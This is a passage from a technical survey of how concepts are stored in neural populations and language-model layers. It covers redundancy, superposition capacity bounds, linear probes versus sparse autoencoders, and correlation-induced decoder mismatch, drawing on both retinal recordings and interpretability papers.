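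Liu and colleagues explain the result with a model in which neurons combine input from the eye with expectations shared across the population. In their simulation of 256 neurons, learning slightly reduced the total information but increased the information in small subsets, especially the smallest. The main analysis of the recordings used only 17 to 55 units at a time, too few to test the prediction about the total. The recordings do show that strong redundancy can accompany better performance.

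### The 2026 debate about single neurons

Marshall and Kirchner treat polysemantic neurons as the normal result of efficient coding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have greatly overestimated how common such neurons are. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative range of a neuron's activations) have one main job. Many responses that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as one job.

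Other work supports parts of this argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

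Redundancy could still be high, because these claims concern how many concepts each neuron serves, not how many neurons contain information about the same concept. A layer with 100 dedicated neurons for each of 100 concepts would be easy to interpret and could also be highly redundant. It would survive damage too, although simple repetition uses more neurons than the shared codes that Marshall and Kirchner describe. Shone and Dunlap's own results fit this picture, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

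Sparse activity does not rule out redundancy either. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. But the set of strong neurons changes with each token, so this does not mean that the model could permanently lose 92% of its neurons. The remaining strong neurons may still duplicate one another.

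The number of neurons that remain is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Interpretable neurons would make it easier to understand what a neuron selected by a probe responds to, but the selection would still not be unique. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individually chosen neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

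## How many concepts one layer can hold in linearly readable form

Redundancy spreads one concept over many units. A layer can also use the same units for many concepts, and even hold more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea from studies of word embeddings in 2016 to a toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. In this picture, every concept has a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the active concepts:

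f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m = Az

Here a_j is the direction of concept j, z_j is its strength in the current input (zero if it is absent), and A is the matrix whose columns are the m directions. If m exceeds the number of units d, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. A probe for concept i with weights b_i then has the score

b_iᵀf = z_i(b_iᵀa_i) + the sum of z_j(b_iᵀa_j) over all other concepts j

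The sum over other concepts is the interference. It varies across inputs depending on which other concepts are present, so it acts as within-class variation.

Suppose two units hold three concepts whose directions are 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. A probe that uses concept 1's direction as its weights scores 1 when only concept 1 is active, 0.5 when concept 2 is active too, and −0.5 when only concept 2 is active. A threshold at 0.25 gets all of these cases right. But if all three concepts are active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when none is active, so superposition works only if few concepts are active at once.

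### Storing a concept and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations have the form f = Az, where z is the vector of concept strengths and A is a fixed matrix. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the units recovers each concept's strength. The first does not imply the second, and Garg and colleagues calculate how many more units the second requires.

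If concepts must be represented linearly but can be decoded nonlinearly, the number of units needed comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. When at most k of the m concepts are active, a number of units proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover every concept's strength exactly. This is also roughly the number of bits needed to specify which concepts are active. Among all sets of strengths that would produce the observed activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This method is nonlinear because the best explanation of one part of the activation depends on what explains the rest.

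Linear accessibility requires many more units. Garg and colleagues require each concept to have a fixed set of weights that gives a score within ε of the concept's true strength, for every combination of at most k active concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that order k² log m units are enough, and that any arrangement of directions needs at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The required number of units therefore grows almost with the square of k instead of in proportion to k.

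The proof that k² log m is enough takes only a few lines. Set every entry of A to +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and use each concept's own direction as its probe. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two directions is an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this average is larger than μ in absolute value by 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of concepts, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below m²exp(−dμ²/2), which is less than 1 once d reaches (4/μ²) ln m. Some matrix must therefore keep every overlap below μ. With k concepts active, the total interference is at most kμ, and choosing μ = ε/k gives

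d = (4k²/ε²) ln m

For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units. But the number of units required rises steeply with k. For a million concepts with ten active at a time and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 22,000 units. With 100 active, it gives 2.2 million, more than the million needed to give each concept its own unit.

The lower bound has to rule out every choice of directions and probes, including cleverly chosen ones. Let C be the m × m table of dot products between probes and directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank cannot exceed d. Say that two concepts interfere if either one's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. The argument then has three steps:

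1. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is below the bound, the rank is too low, so every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts contains at least one interfering pair.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each concept and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem says that a graph with a line inside every group of this size has at least 2km lines. With m probes, at least one probe must respond too strongly to 2k other concepts.
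3. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those k concepts active pushes the probe off by more than k · ε/k = ε, so the recovery fails.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between linear and nonlinear recovery with a million concepts, 100 of them active. It estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 units and linear recovery 20,000, which puts a typical layer of 4,096 units between the two. These estimates set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, so they show how the required width scales but not how wide a real layer must be.

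### Thresholds, activation functions and sparse autoencoders

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds if the probe adds a bias and passes its score through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the output σ(bᵀf + c) is positive exactly when a concept is present, where σ is an increasing function. Inputs with the concept then have higher values of bᵀf than inputs without it, so a plain linear probe with a threshold can also separate them. The lower bound also applies to this easier task, in which concepts are either present or absent and the probe doesn't have to measure their strength.

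An activation function can still help a decoder estimate a concept's strength. Suppose one unit stores two concepts as z₁ − z₂, and each is independently present in 1% of inputs with a strength of 1. The best linear estimate of z₁ has an R² of 0.5, because half of the unit's variance comes from z₂. Applying ReLU raises R² to 0.99, because the result is wrong only when both concepts are present. A low R² from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists as an open problem how many units this kind of decoder needs in general.

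The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has the same quadratic limit as a linear probe, because it computes each feature as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a bias, followed by ReLU or a similar function. This limit applies less directly to encoders that keep only the k largest scores, because their threshold varies from input to input.

Sparse autoencoders have two vectors for each feature, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's true direction. In the framework of Garg and colleagues, a concept has both a representation vector a_i and a probe vector b_i, and these can differ. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, the probe for "cat" needs to be perpendicular to the direction for "happy", so it can't be parallel to the direction for "cat". Garg and colleagues construct examples in which each concept's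 two vectors are nearly perpendicular. These examples require long vectors. If all vectors have length close to 1 and the errors are small, a concept's two vectors must nearly coincide.

### The typical case

The quadratic cost comes from the worst combination of concepts, in which all k push a probe the same way. Most inputs are not like this. Suppose the concept directions are random vectors of length 1. The dot product of two of them has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. If k other concepts are active with a strength of 1, some raise the probe's score and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel. Their variances add up to k/d. The concept itself shifts the score by 1, which gives

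d′ ≈ 1 / √(k/d) = √(d/k)

In a layer of 4,096 units, d′ is 6.4 with 100 active concepts and 2.0 with 1,000. If the interference is Gaussian, these values allow 99.9% and 84% accuracy, respectively, on balanced classes. The formula for d′ does not include the total number of concepts.

The derivation assumes that directions are random, that concepts occur independently and with equal strength, and that nothing else varies. A concept half as strong as the others has half the d′. The number k counts only concepts that vary between inputs, because a concept that is always active shifts every score equally, and adjusting the threshold can correct for this. A dataset of short sentences about cities may have few varying concepts, so a probe can do far better on it than on ordinary text from the same layer.

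The probe in this derivation uses the concept's own direction as its weights. The best linear readout, Σ⁻¹Δμ, would also exploit any directions with little interference, but when m is much larger than d, the concepts spread their interference almost evenly over all directions. For random directions, random matrix theory gives

d′² ≈ (d/k) · m/(m − d)

The extra factor raises d′ by 0.2% for a million concepts in 4,096 units, and by 41% when there are only twice as many concepts as units.

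*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic data for checking the simple formula. Its activations have 768 units and were generated from 16,384 known concepts, about 34 of which were active at a time. The formula gives a d′ of 4.8, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9996. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts had an average AUROC of 0.9999. The concepts were correlated and varied in strength, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted their directions to reduce overlap, which may explain why the probes slightly beat the formula.

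Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns the same idea into a guarantee. If the directions are random, the set of k active concepts is fixed in advance and there is no other noise, then

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

keeps the interference on every concept below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In simulations with up to 4,096 concepts and 24 active, a Gaussian approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. This requirement grows as k log m, much like that of nonlinear recovery. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative, because it relies on evidence from other studies, and adds that nothing guarantees uniformly random directions in a real model.

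The table compares the two guarantees for a million concepts, a tolerance of 0.5 and, in the typical case, a 1% chance of failure.

| Active concepts | d′ for one concept, 4,096 units | Units needed, typical combination | Units sufficient for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,500 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 15,000 | 1 million (one per concept) |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 150,000 | 1 million (one per concept) |

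The guarantee a probe needs depends on how it is used. Average accuracy on ordinary text depends on typical combinations of concepts, but an adversary who can choose the input can search for a combination that makes the probe fail. Some rare combinations can cause errors because a model may use similar directions for concepts that usually occur together. In Vompa's example, the overlap between "Christmas" and "December" helps a probe on most texts but hurts it on "Christmas in July".

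Reading all of the concepts at once is also harder than reading one. With 100 of a million concepts active in 4,096 units, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 catches almost every active concept but produces about 690 false alarms. A threshold of 0.7 produces about four false alarms and misses about three active concepts. In very wide layers, where the interference is small, the threshold can sit just below 1. The chance of a false alarm at threshold t is roughly exp(−t²d/2k), so ln m can be as large as t²d/(2k) before false alarms appear. Moving t from 0.5 to nearly 1 quadruples this limit, which raises the possible number of concepts to its fourth power. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that the same choice of bias, which sets the threshold, has the same effect on layers that compute conjunctions, such as whether two concepts are both present. The bias does not change how the required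 width grows with k.

A single layer of conjunctions can thus have exponential capacity, but known constructions for whole logical circuits have much lower limits. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises earlier constructions in which a network of width d computes a sparse logical circuit in superposition. One handles circuits of width around d^1.5, and another comes close to d² by applying a threshold after every step to remove interference.

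### Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so in principle it could find a model's own concepts and give a probe better inputs than raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods.

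Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher who chooses the best method on validation data would benefit from adding autoencoder probes to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The extra option also did not help when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test set is shifted, so for those cases they compared single probes directly. Logistic regression on raw activations did better on average.

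A feature can be narrower than the concept. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English words.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each feature's highest value across all tokens, but fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a way to combine tokens too. The autoencoders did do well on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single autoencoder feature classified the mislabelled examples much better than logistic regression did.

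Interference cannot be the whole reason for these results. In the synthetic benchmark, every concept has a direction by construction, and linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) The best sparse autoencoder reached only about 0.88. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their score shows that the concepts were linearly readable even though the autoencoders failed to isolate them. The autoencoders had only 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, which makes them more likely to mix several concepts in one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect autoencoders trained on real models to have fewer features than concepts too.

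Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by replacing one part of the autoencoder at a time. They simulated concepts in superposition and tested decoders on combinations missing from the training data. An iterative decoder given the true directions was about 97% accurate at every size tested, up to 10,000 concepts. Giving the same decoder the directions that an autoencoder had learned did not help, because many of those directions were wrong. With directions learned by a classical method, the iterative decoder was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe, when there were at most 500 concepts, but it was less accurate than the probe in larger simulations. In one of their settings, 100 concepts with ten active shared 47 units. That is far more crowded than 100 active concepts in 4,096 units, so if real layers are less crowded, this setting exaggerates the problem for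 linear probes.

The difference was small on real activations. Across eight text classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, the iterative decoder averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the autoencoder 94.6%. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the advantage on new combinations is still untested in language models.

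Vompa found that an iterative autoencoder, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next, cut the damage to a language model's predictions by more than half compared with a standard encoder. In the synthetic benchmark, however, the same kind of autoencoder reconstructed activations best but detected the true concepts poorly, because it had learned to use the overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

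In more recent work, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about what autoencoders find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that if activations are sparse sums of directions and the inputs are varied enough, no other equally compact set of directions fits the activations. The theory predicts that larger autoencoders will keep the most common concepts found by smaller ones and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, and about 70% of the features found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches at every larger size. This supports the idea of a stable set of concepts, but stable features need not make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder width made little difference to probe performance.

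### Exclusive-or combinations

Some concepts are combinations of others. The exclusive-or of A and B is true when exactly one of them is. If a layer stores only A and B, each along its own direction, a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right, as in the earlier example with two numbers. A third direction for "both A and B" solves it, because

A xor B = A + B − 2(A and B)

A layer could not give every pair of concepts a direction as strong as a single concept's. When 100 concepts are active, so are 4,950 pairs. If each pair had such a direction, 5,050 directions would interfere with each other, and in a layer of 4,096 units d′ would fall from 6.4 to 0.9. The layer can therefore give strong directions to only some pairs, or weak directions to many.

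Even so, linear probes can read some exclusive-ors that seem to have no use. For sentences about cities, a probe on LLaMA-2-13B can tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of A and B is true, where A means that the sentence begins with "Alice:" rather than "Bob:" and B means that it contains the word "not". After a random shuffle of the model's weights, a probe does no better than the 75% available from A and B alone, so the result does not seem to be an accident of the architecture. The exclusive-or varies along directions with less variance than either A or B, as the capacity argument would suggest, but it is still easy to read, perhaps because little else varies among such similar sentences. One proposed explanation is that the model computes A slightly differently when B is true, and a probe can detect the difference.

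Exclusive-or directions can make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for A on data where B is always false. A and A xor B are identical there, so the probe uses both directions. When B is true, A xor B is the opposite of A. If the two directions are equally strong, they cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. If the exclusive-or direction is half as strong, the probe keeps 60% of its separation between true and false cases of A. A check for correlations between A and B would not have revealed the problem, because B never varied in the training data. Probes often generalise between datasets, which suggests that most exclusive-or directions are weak compared with those of the basic concepts.

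### Curved representations

A quantity can also follow a curve through activation space. For example, two units might represent an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). A linear probe can distinguish 0° from 10° by measuring the point's height, which rises with θ there but falls with θ on the opposite side of the circle. No single direction tracks the angle around the whole circle, although a suitable linear probe can pick out any small range of angles.

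Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found curves of this kind in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution, so its activations had to reflect an estimate of the mean and spread. As the true mean rose from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve.

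Nine linear probes, one for each value of the mean, identified the correct value with 87% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99% at the last. The probes' weights changed gradually from one value to the next, and Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values. Linear probes could therefore read the mean everywhere on the curve, although no single direction represented it along the whole curve.

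The curve also matters for changing what the model does. Moving an activation in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 takes it off the curve. When the predicted mean reached 500 on this path, the predicted spread was much too large. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its correct value.

Counting concepts is ambiguous when their values lie on a curve, as the days of the week can. Vompa argues that each value, such as Monday, can still be a linearly separable point. On this view, a curve is a family of related concepts, and the theory of superposition still applies. But neighbouring values have similar directions and never occur together, so the formulas for random, independent concepts do not describe them.

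### Why linear probes work so often

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer's architecture forces a network to arrange its concepts so that a linear probe can read them. The mathematics of superposition does not require this. Attention copies information between tokens through a linear map, and the model's last step, the unembedding, scores each vocabulary token with a weighted sum of the final activation's components. If such a step reads a concept with weights w, changes to the activation perpendicular to w don't affect what it reads, so the information it uses must lie along the same direction in every context.

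The theorem assumes that a linear step can decode the concept, so it does not prove that every concept a model uses is linearly readable. The MLP blocks between attention steps are nonlinear and can compute an exclusive-or, so a concept that only these blocks use does not have to be linearly readable.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded too.

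This suggests that linear readability depends partly on which component uses a layer's output next. In an ordinary language model, the pressure to represent concepts linearly should be strongest just before the unembedding, and for concepts that help predict the next token. In a middle layer, attention creates some of the same pressure, but the MLP blocks can use concepts in nonlinear forms that a linear probe may miss.

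## Probes fitted to the wrong statistics

A probe can decode a concept poorly even when the concept is linearly decodable from the layer. The value d′² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ measures how well the best linear readout separates the classes, and the weights of that readout depend on both Δμ and Σ. A probe that ignores part of Σ, or that was trained on data unlike the data it is used on, has different weights and separates the classes less well, a loss called decoder mismatch.

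### Decoder efficiency

For any weights w, the squared separation of the two classes is

(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this never exceeds ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. The probe's efficiency is the ratio of the first quantity to the second. A probe with 50% efficiency does as well as the best probe would if the layer's d′² were half as large.

Suppose a concept raises the activation of unit 1 by 1 and that of unit 2 by 0.5. Both units have a within-class variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

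| Readout | Weights | d′ | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.55, −0.40 | 1.36 | 75.1% | 100% |
| Unit 1 alone | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 69.1% | 54% |
| Probe that ignores the correlation | 1, 0.5 | 0.85 | 66.5% | 39% |

If the units varied independently, adding unit 2 would raise d′ from 1 to 1.12. Because they vary together, adding it adds more of the same noise to the score, and d′ falls to 0.85. The best probe subtracts unit 2 instead. This loses some signal but cancels most of the noise in unit 1, because unit 2 predicts that noise well.

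More generally, suppose the concept shifts unit 2 by a fraction s of the amount it shifts unit 1. Ignoring the correlation ρ is then worse than discarding unit 2 whenever ρ > s(1 + s²)/2. For s = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.31. If the shifts are equal, ignoring the correlation does not make the probe any worse, however strong the correlation is.

A probe that uses Δμ as its weights is fully efficient exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, as it is in the equal-shift case. Correlations can therefore lower d′ greatly even when no decoder could do better than this probe. In the earlier example of 100 units with equal shifts, a correlation of 0.1 cut d′² from 25 to 2.3, yet summing the units was still the best readout. Information-limiting correlations also lower d′ without changing the best weights.

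If the largest variance along any eigenvector is κ times the smallest, a probe with weights Δμ has an efficiency of at least 4κ/(1 + κ)², by Kantorovich's inequality. In the two-unit example, κ is 19 and the minimum efficiency is 19%, which occurs when unit 2 has no signal and only helps cancel noise. With κ = 1,000, efficiency can be as low as 0.4%.

### Retinal populations that decode worse than one cell

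The same failure occurs in real neurons. In *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020) recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output, in pieces of rat retina. They showed the retina a flickering checkerboard at two light levels, comparable to daylight and moonlight. Noise correlations between neighbouring cells were stronger at the moonlight level.

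Ruda and Field's team fitted two models of how groups of neighbouring cells respond to the checkerboard. In the coupled model, one cell's spikes could influence the predicted activity of its neighbours, which reproduced the noise correlations. The independent model left this influence out. The team then inverted each model with Bayes' rule to estimate the brightness of one square over six frames, and compared the results with an estimate from the central cell alone.

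| Cell type and light level | Extra information from the coupled decoder | How often the single cell beat the independent decoder | Single cell's lead in groups where it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, daylight | 22% | 50% | 19% |
| Transient, moonlight | 105% | 83% | 75% |
| Sustained, daylight | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Sustained, moonlight | 4% | 28% | 1% |

OFF-brisk transient and OFF-brisk sustained cells both respond to darkening, but the sustained cells have much weaker noise correlations. When a group of transient cells fires at once, the independent decoder counts each cell as separate evidence and infers a large drop in brightness, even though much of the burst may be shared noise.

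The single-cell decoder used the same parameters for its cell as the independent model did, so poor fitting cannot explain the result. The exact percentages depend on the models, which explained about 59% of the variance in firing rates. Ruda and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a two-cell calculation with d′². It appeared when noise correlations were strong and had the same sign as the signal correlation, as in the two-unit example above.

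Ignoring correlations often harms decoding much less than this. In *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018) decoded leftward and rightward motion from 17 populations of neurons in the visual cortex of marmosets. They trained one decoder on the real responses and another on responses shuffled to remove the correlations. When both were tested on real responses, the motion strength they needed for 82% accuracy differed by a median of only 1.6%. This may be because most of the populations mixed neurons that preferred opposite directions. A decoder that ignores correlations already subtracts the responses of such neurons from each other, which cancels shared noise.

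### What a loss of information measures

The theory of such decoders predates these recordings. In *Population Decoding Based on an Unfaithful Model*, Wu, Nakahara and colleagues studied maximum-likelihood decoders whose model of the neurons omits correlations. A decoder may be unfaithful because nobody knows exactly how the brain encodes a stimulus, or because a simpler model saves computation. They proved that the omission does not reduce accuracy asymptotically if correlations are uniform or extend only over a limited range. Wu, Nakahara and Amari returned to the subject in *Population Coding with Correlation and an Unfaithful Model* (2001). The eigenvector rule explains the uniform case if tuning curves are evenly spaced. A small change in the stimulus then raises as many responses as it lowers, so the signal is perpendicular to noise that raises or lowers all responses together.

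Nirenberg and Latham proposed a measure of the loss in bits. Let p(y | h) be the true probability of the concept given the activity, and q(y | h) the probability that a decoder computes by assuming independence. Their measure is the average of

log₂ [p(y | h) / q(y | h)]

over the concepts and activity that actually occur. It became the subject of a dispute with Schneidman, Bialek and Berry, which *Correlation and independence in the neural code* later examined using the geometry of probability distributions.

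This loss can exceed the total information available. Ten exact copies of a unit with a d′ of 1 together carry 0.16 bits of information about a balanced yes-or-no concept. A decoder that assumes the copies are independent adds them up. The sum is the best possible score, so the decoder's efficiency in terms of d′² is 100%, but the log odds it computes are ten times too large. It is therefore extremely confident when it is wrong, and the loss is about 2.1 bits.

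A later measure, I*, separates overconfidence from information that the decoder cannot recover. It raises the decoder's assumed likelihoods to a power β and chooses the β that gives the most information:

I* = max over β of E[log₂ (q(h | y)^β / Σ p(y′) q(h | y′)^β)]

where the sum runs over all values y′ of the concept. For the ten copies, β = 0.1 corrects the log odds and nothing is lost. For the two-unit example, the best β is 0.58, but a real loss remains because the weights themselves are wrong. According to *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, I* came from information theory and only later entered neuroscience. A similar distinction applies to probes, since AUROC ignores overconfidence and log loss penalises it.

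Another source of disagreement is that removing correlations from the data and ignoring them in the decoder are different operations. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* describes nine measures, some for decoders used on the distribution they were built for and some for mismatched decoders, and mentions "heated debates" over their merits. In the equal-shift example, removing correlations multiplies d′² by 11, while ignoring them does not lower it. Chaplin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their recordings. In the populations where correlations harmed decoding most, a decoder that ignored them did about as well as one that had learned them.

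### Difference of means and logistic regression

Three linear probes are common in work on language models. The difference of means uses Δμ as its weights, so it ignores correlations between units and differences in their variance. The whitened difference of means uses Σ⁻¹Δμ. Logistic regression finds weights by minimising the average log loss on labelled examples.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression converges to the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data is unlimited. But real training sets can often be perfectly separated, and logistic regression without a penalty then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on the examples nearest to it rather than on the covariance of the whole class.

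A penalty on large weights moves a probe towards the difference of means. Ridge regression, for instance, has weights proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the two-unit example, λ = 0 gives the best probe, λ = 0.8 gives unit 2 a weight of zero, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. Two researchers who both report a "linear probe" may therefore have used different directions. Some penalty is usually sensible, because errors in estimating Σ can make a theoretically optimal probe worse than a crude one.

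*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a simple direction with a full linear probe on the same activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction, a single axis found without training a classifier, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.938, while the probe reached 0.989. If the scores are Gaussian, d′ is about 2.2 for the axis and about 3.2 for the probe, so the axis has an efficiency of 45% relative to the probe.

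### Filters and patterns

A less efficient direction may still be the right one for other purposes. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in brain imaging. A filter is the weights that best decode a concept from activity, and a pattern is the direction in which activity moves when the concept changes. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern is Δμ and the filter is Σ⁻¹Δμ. They point in the same direction when within-class variation is equal in all directions. Multiplying a filter by the covariance gives the pattern, up to scale.

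In the two-unit example, the pattern (1, 0.5) and the filter (0.55, −0.40) are 63° apart. The filter gives unit 2 a negative weight although the concept raises its activity. If the concept had no effect on unit 2, the filter would be proportional to (1, −0.9), so a unit that contains no information about the concept on its own would get a large weight. Like redundancy, correlated variation is a reason not to infer a unit's role from its weight.

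In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept directions in image networks. In one experiment, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, so that networks could learn it as a shortcut. They found the concept's true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern was closer than the filter to this direction, although the filter was generally better at separating images with the timestamp from those without it.

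Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the chosen direction. With the timestamp on every test image, a ResNet18's accuracy was 54% before correction, at most 60% after correction with a filter, and 73% after correction with the pattern. Correction with the pattern also reduced accuracy on clean images more, from 84% to 76%. They still recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present.

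The pattern is the right direction to use when changing a model because it describes how activations move when the concept appears. Suppose a later layer computes a weighted sum uᵀh. When the concept appears, h moves by Δμ on average, so the sum changes by uᵀΔμ. Making the layer insensitive to the concept therefore requires u to be perpendicular to the pattern Δμ, not to the filter. Erasing a concept works similarly. After the filter direction is projected out of the two-unit activations, a new probe still reaches a d′ of 0.73. Projecting out the pattern instead makes the class means equal, so a linear probe has nothing left to use.

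Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, connect filters and patterns by a single dial. For each direction v of length 1, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between the concept and the activation's component along v, and V(v) the variance of that component. They choose the direction that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

At γ = 0, only prediction matters, and the result is the filter. At γ = 1, the product is proportional to (vᵀΔμ)², so the result is the difference of means. As γ grows, the direction turns towards the first principal component, which is computed without using the concept.

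The test used photographs of birds in which every land bird in the training set appeared on land and every water bird on water. A classifier on top of the frozen vision model DINOv2 learned to tell the birds apart, with a penalty for relying on the direction that represented the background. At the filter end, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ and levelled off for γ between 1 and 2. Penalizing the difference-of-means direction gave more than 94%. For the nonlinear classifier, γ = 1.5 was about 1.5 points better than the difference of means.

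Fel and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to the low variance along its direction. Penalizing the classifier along that direction still lets it use the larger background signal in other directions. Estimation error may also have contributed, since they fitted these directions to a validation set of only 512 images with 384 dimensions each.

Marks and Tegmark made a similar comparison in language models. They asked LLaMA-2 models whether statements about the meanings of Spanish words were true. While the model processed a false statement, they added a truth direction to its activations. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

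| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

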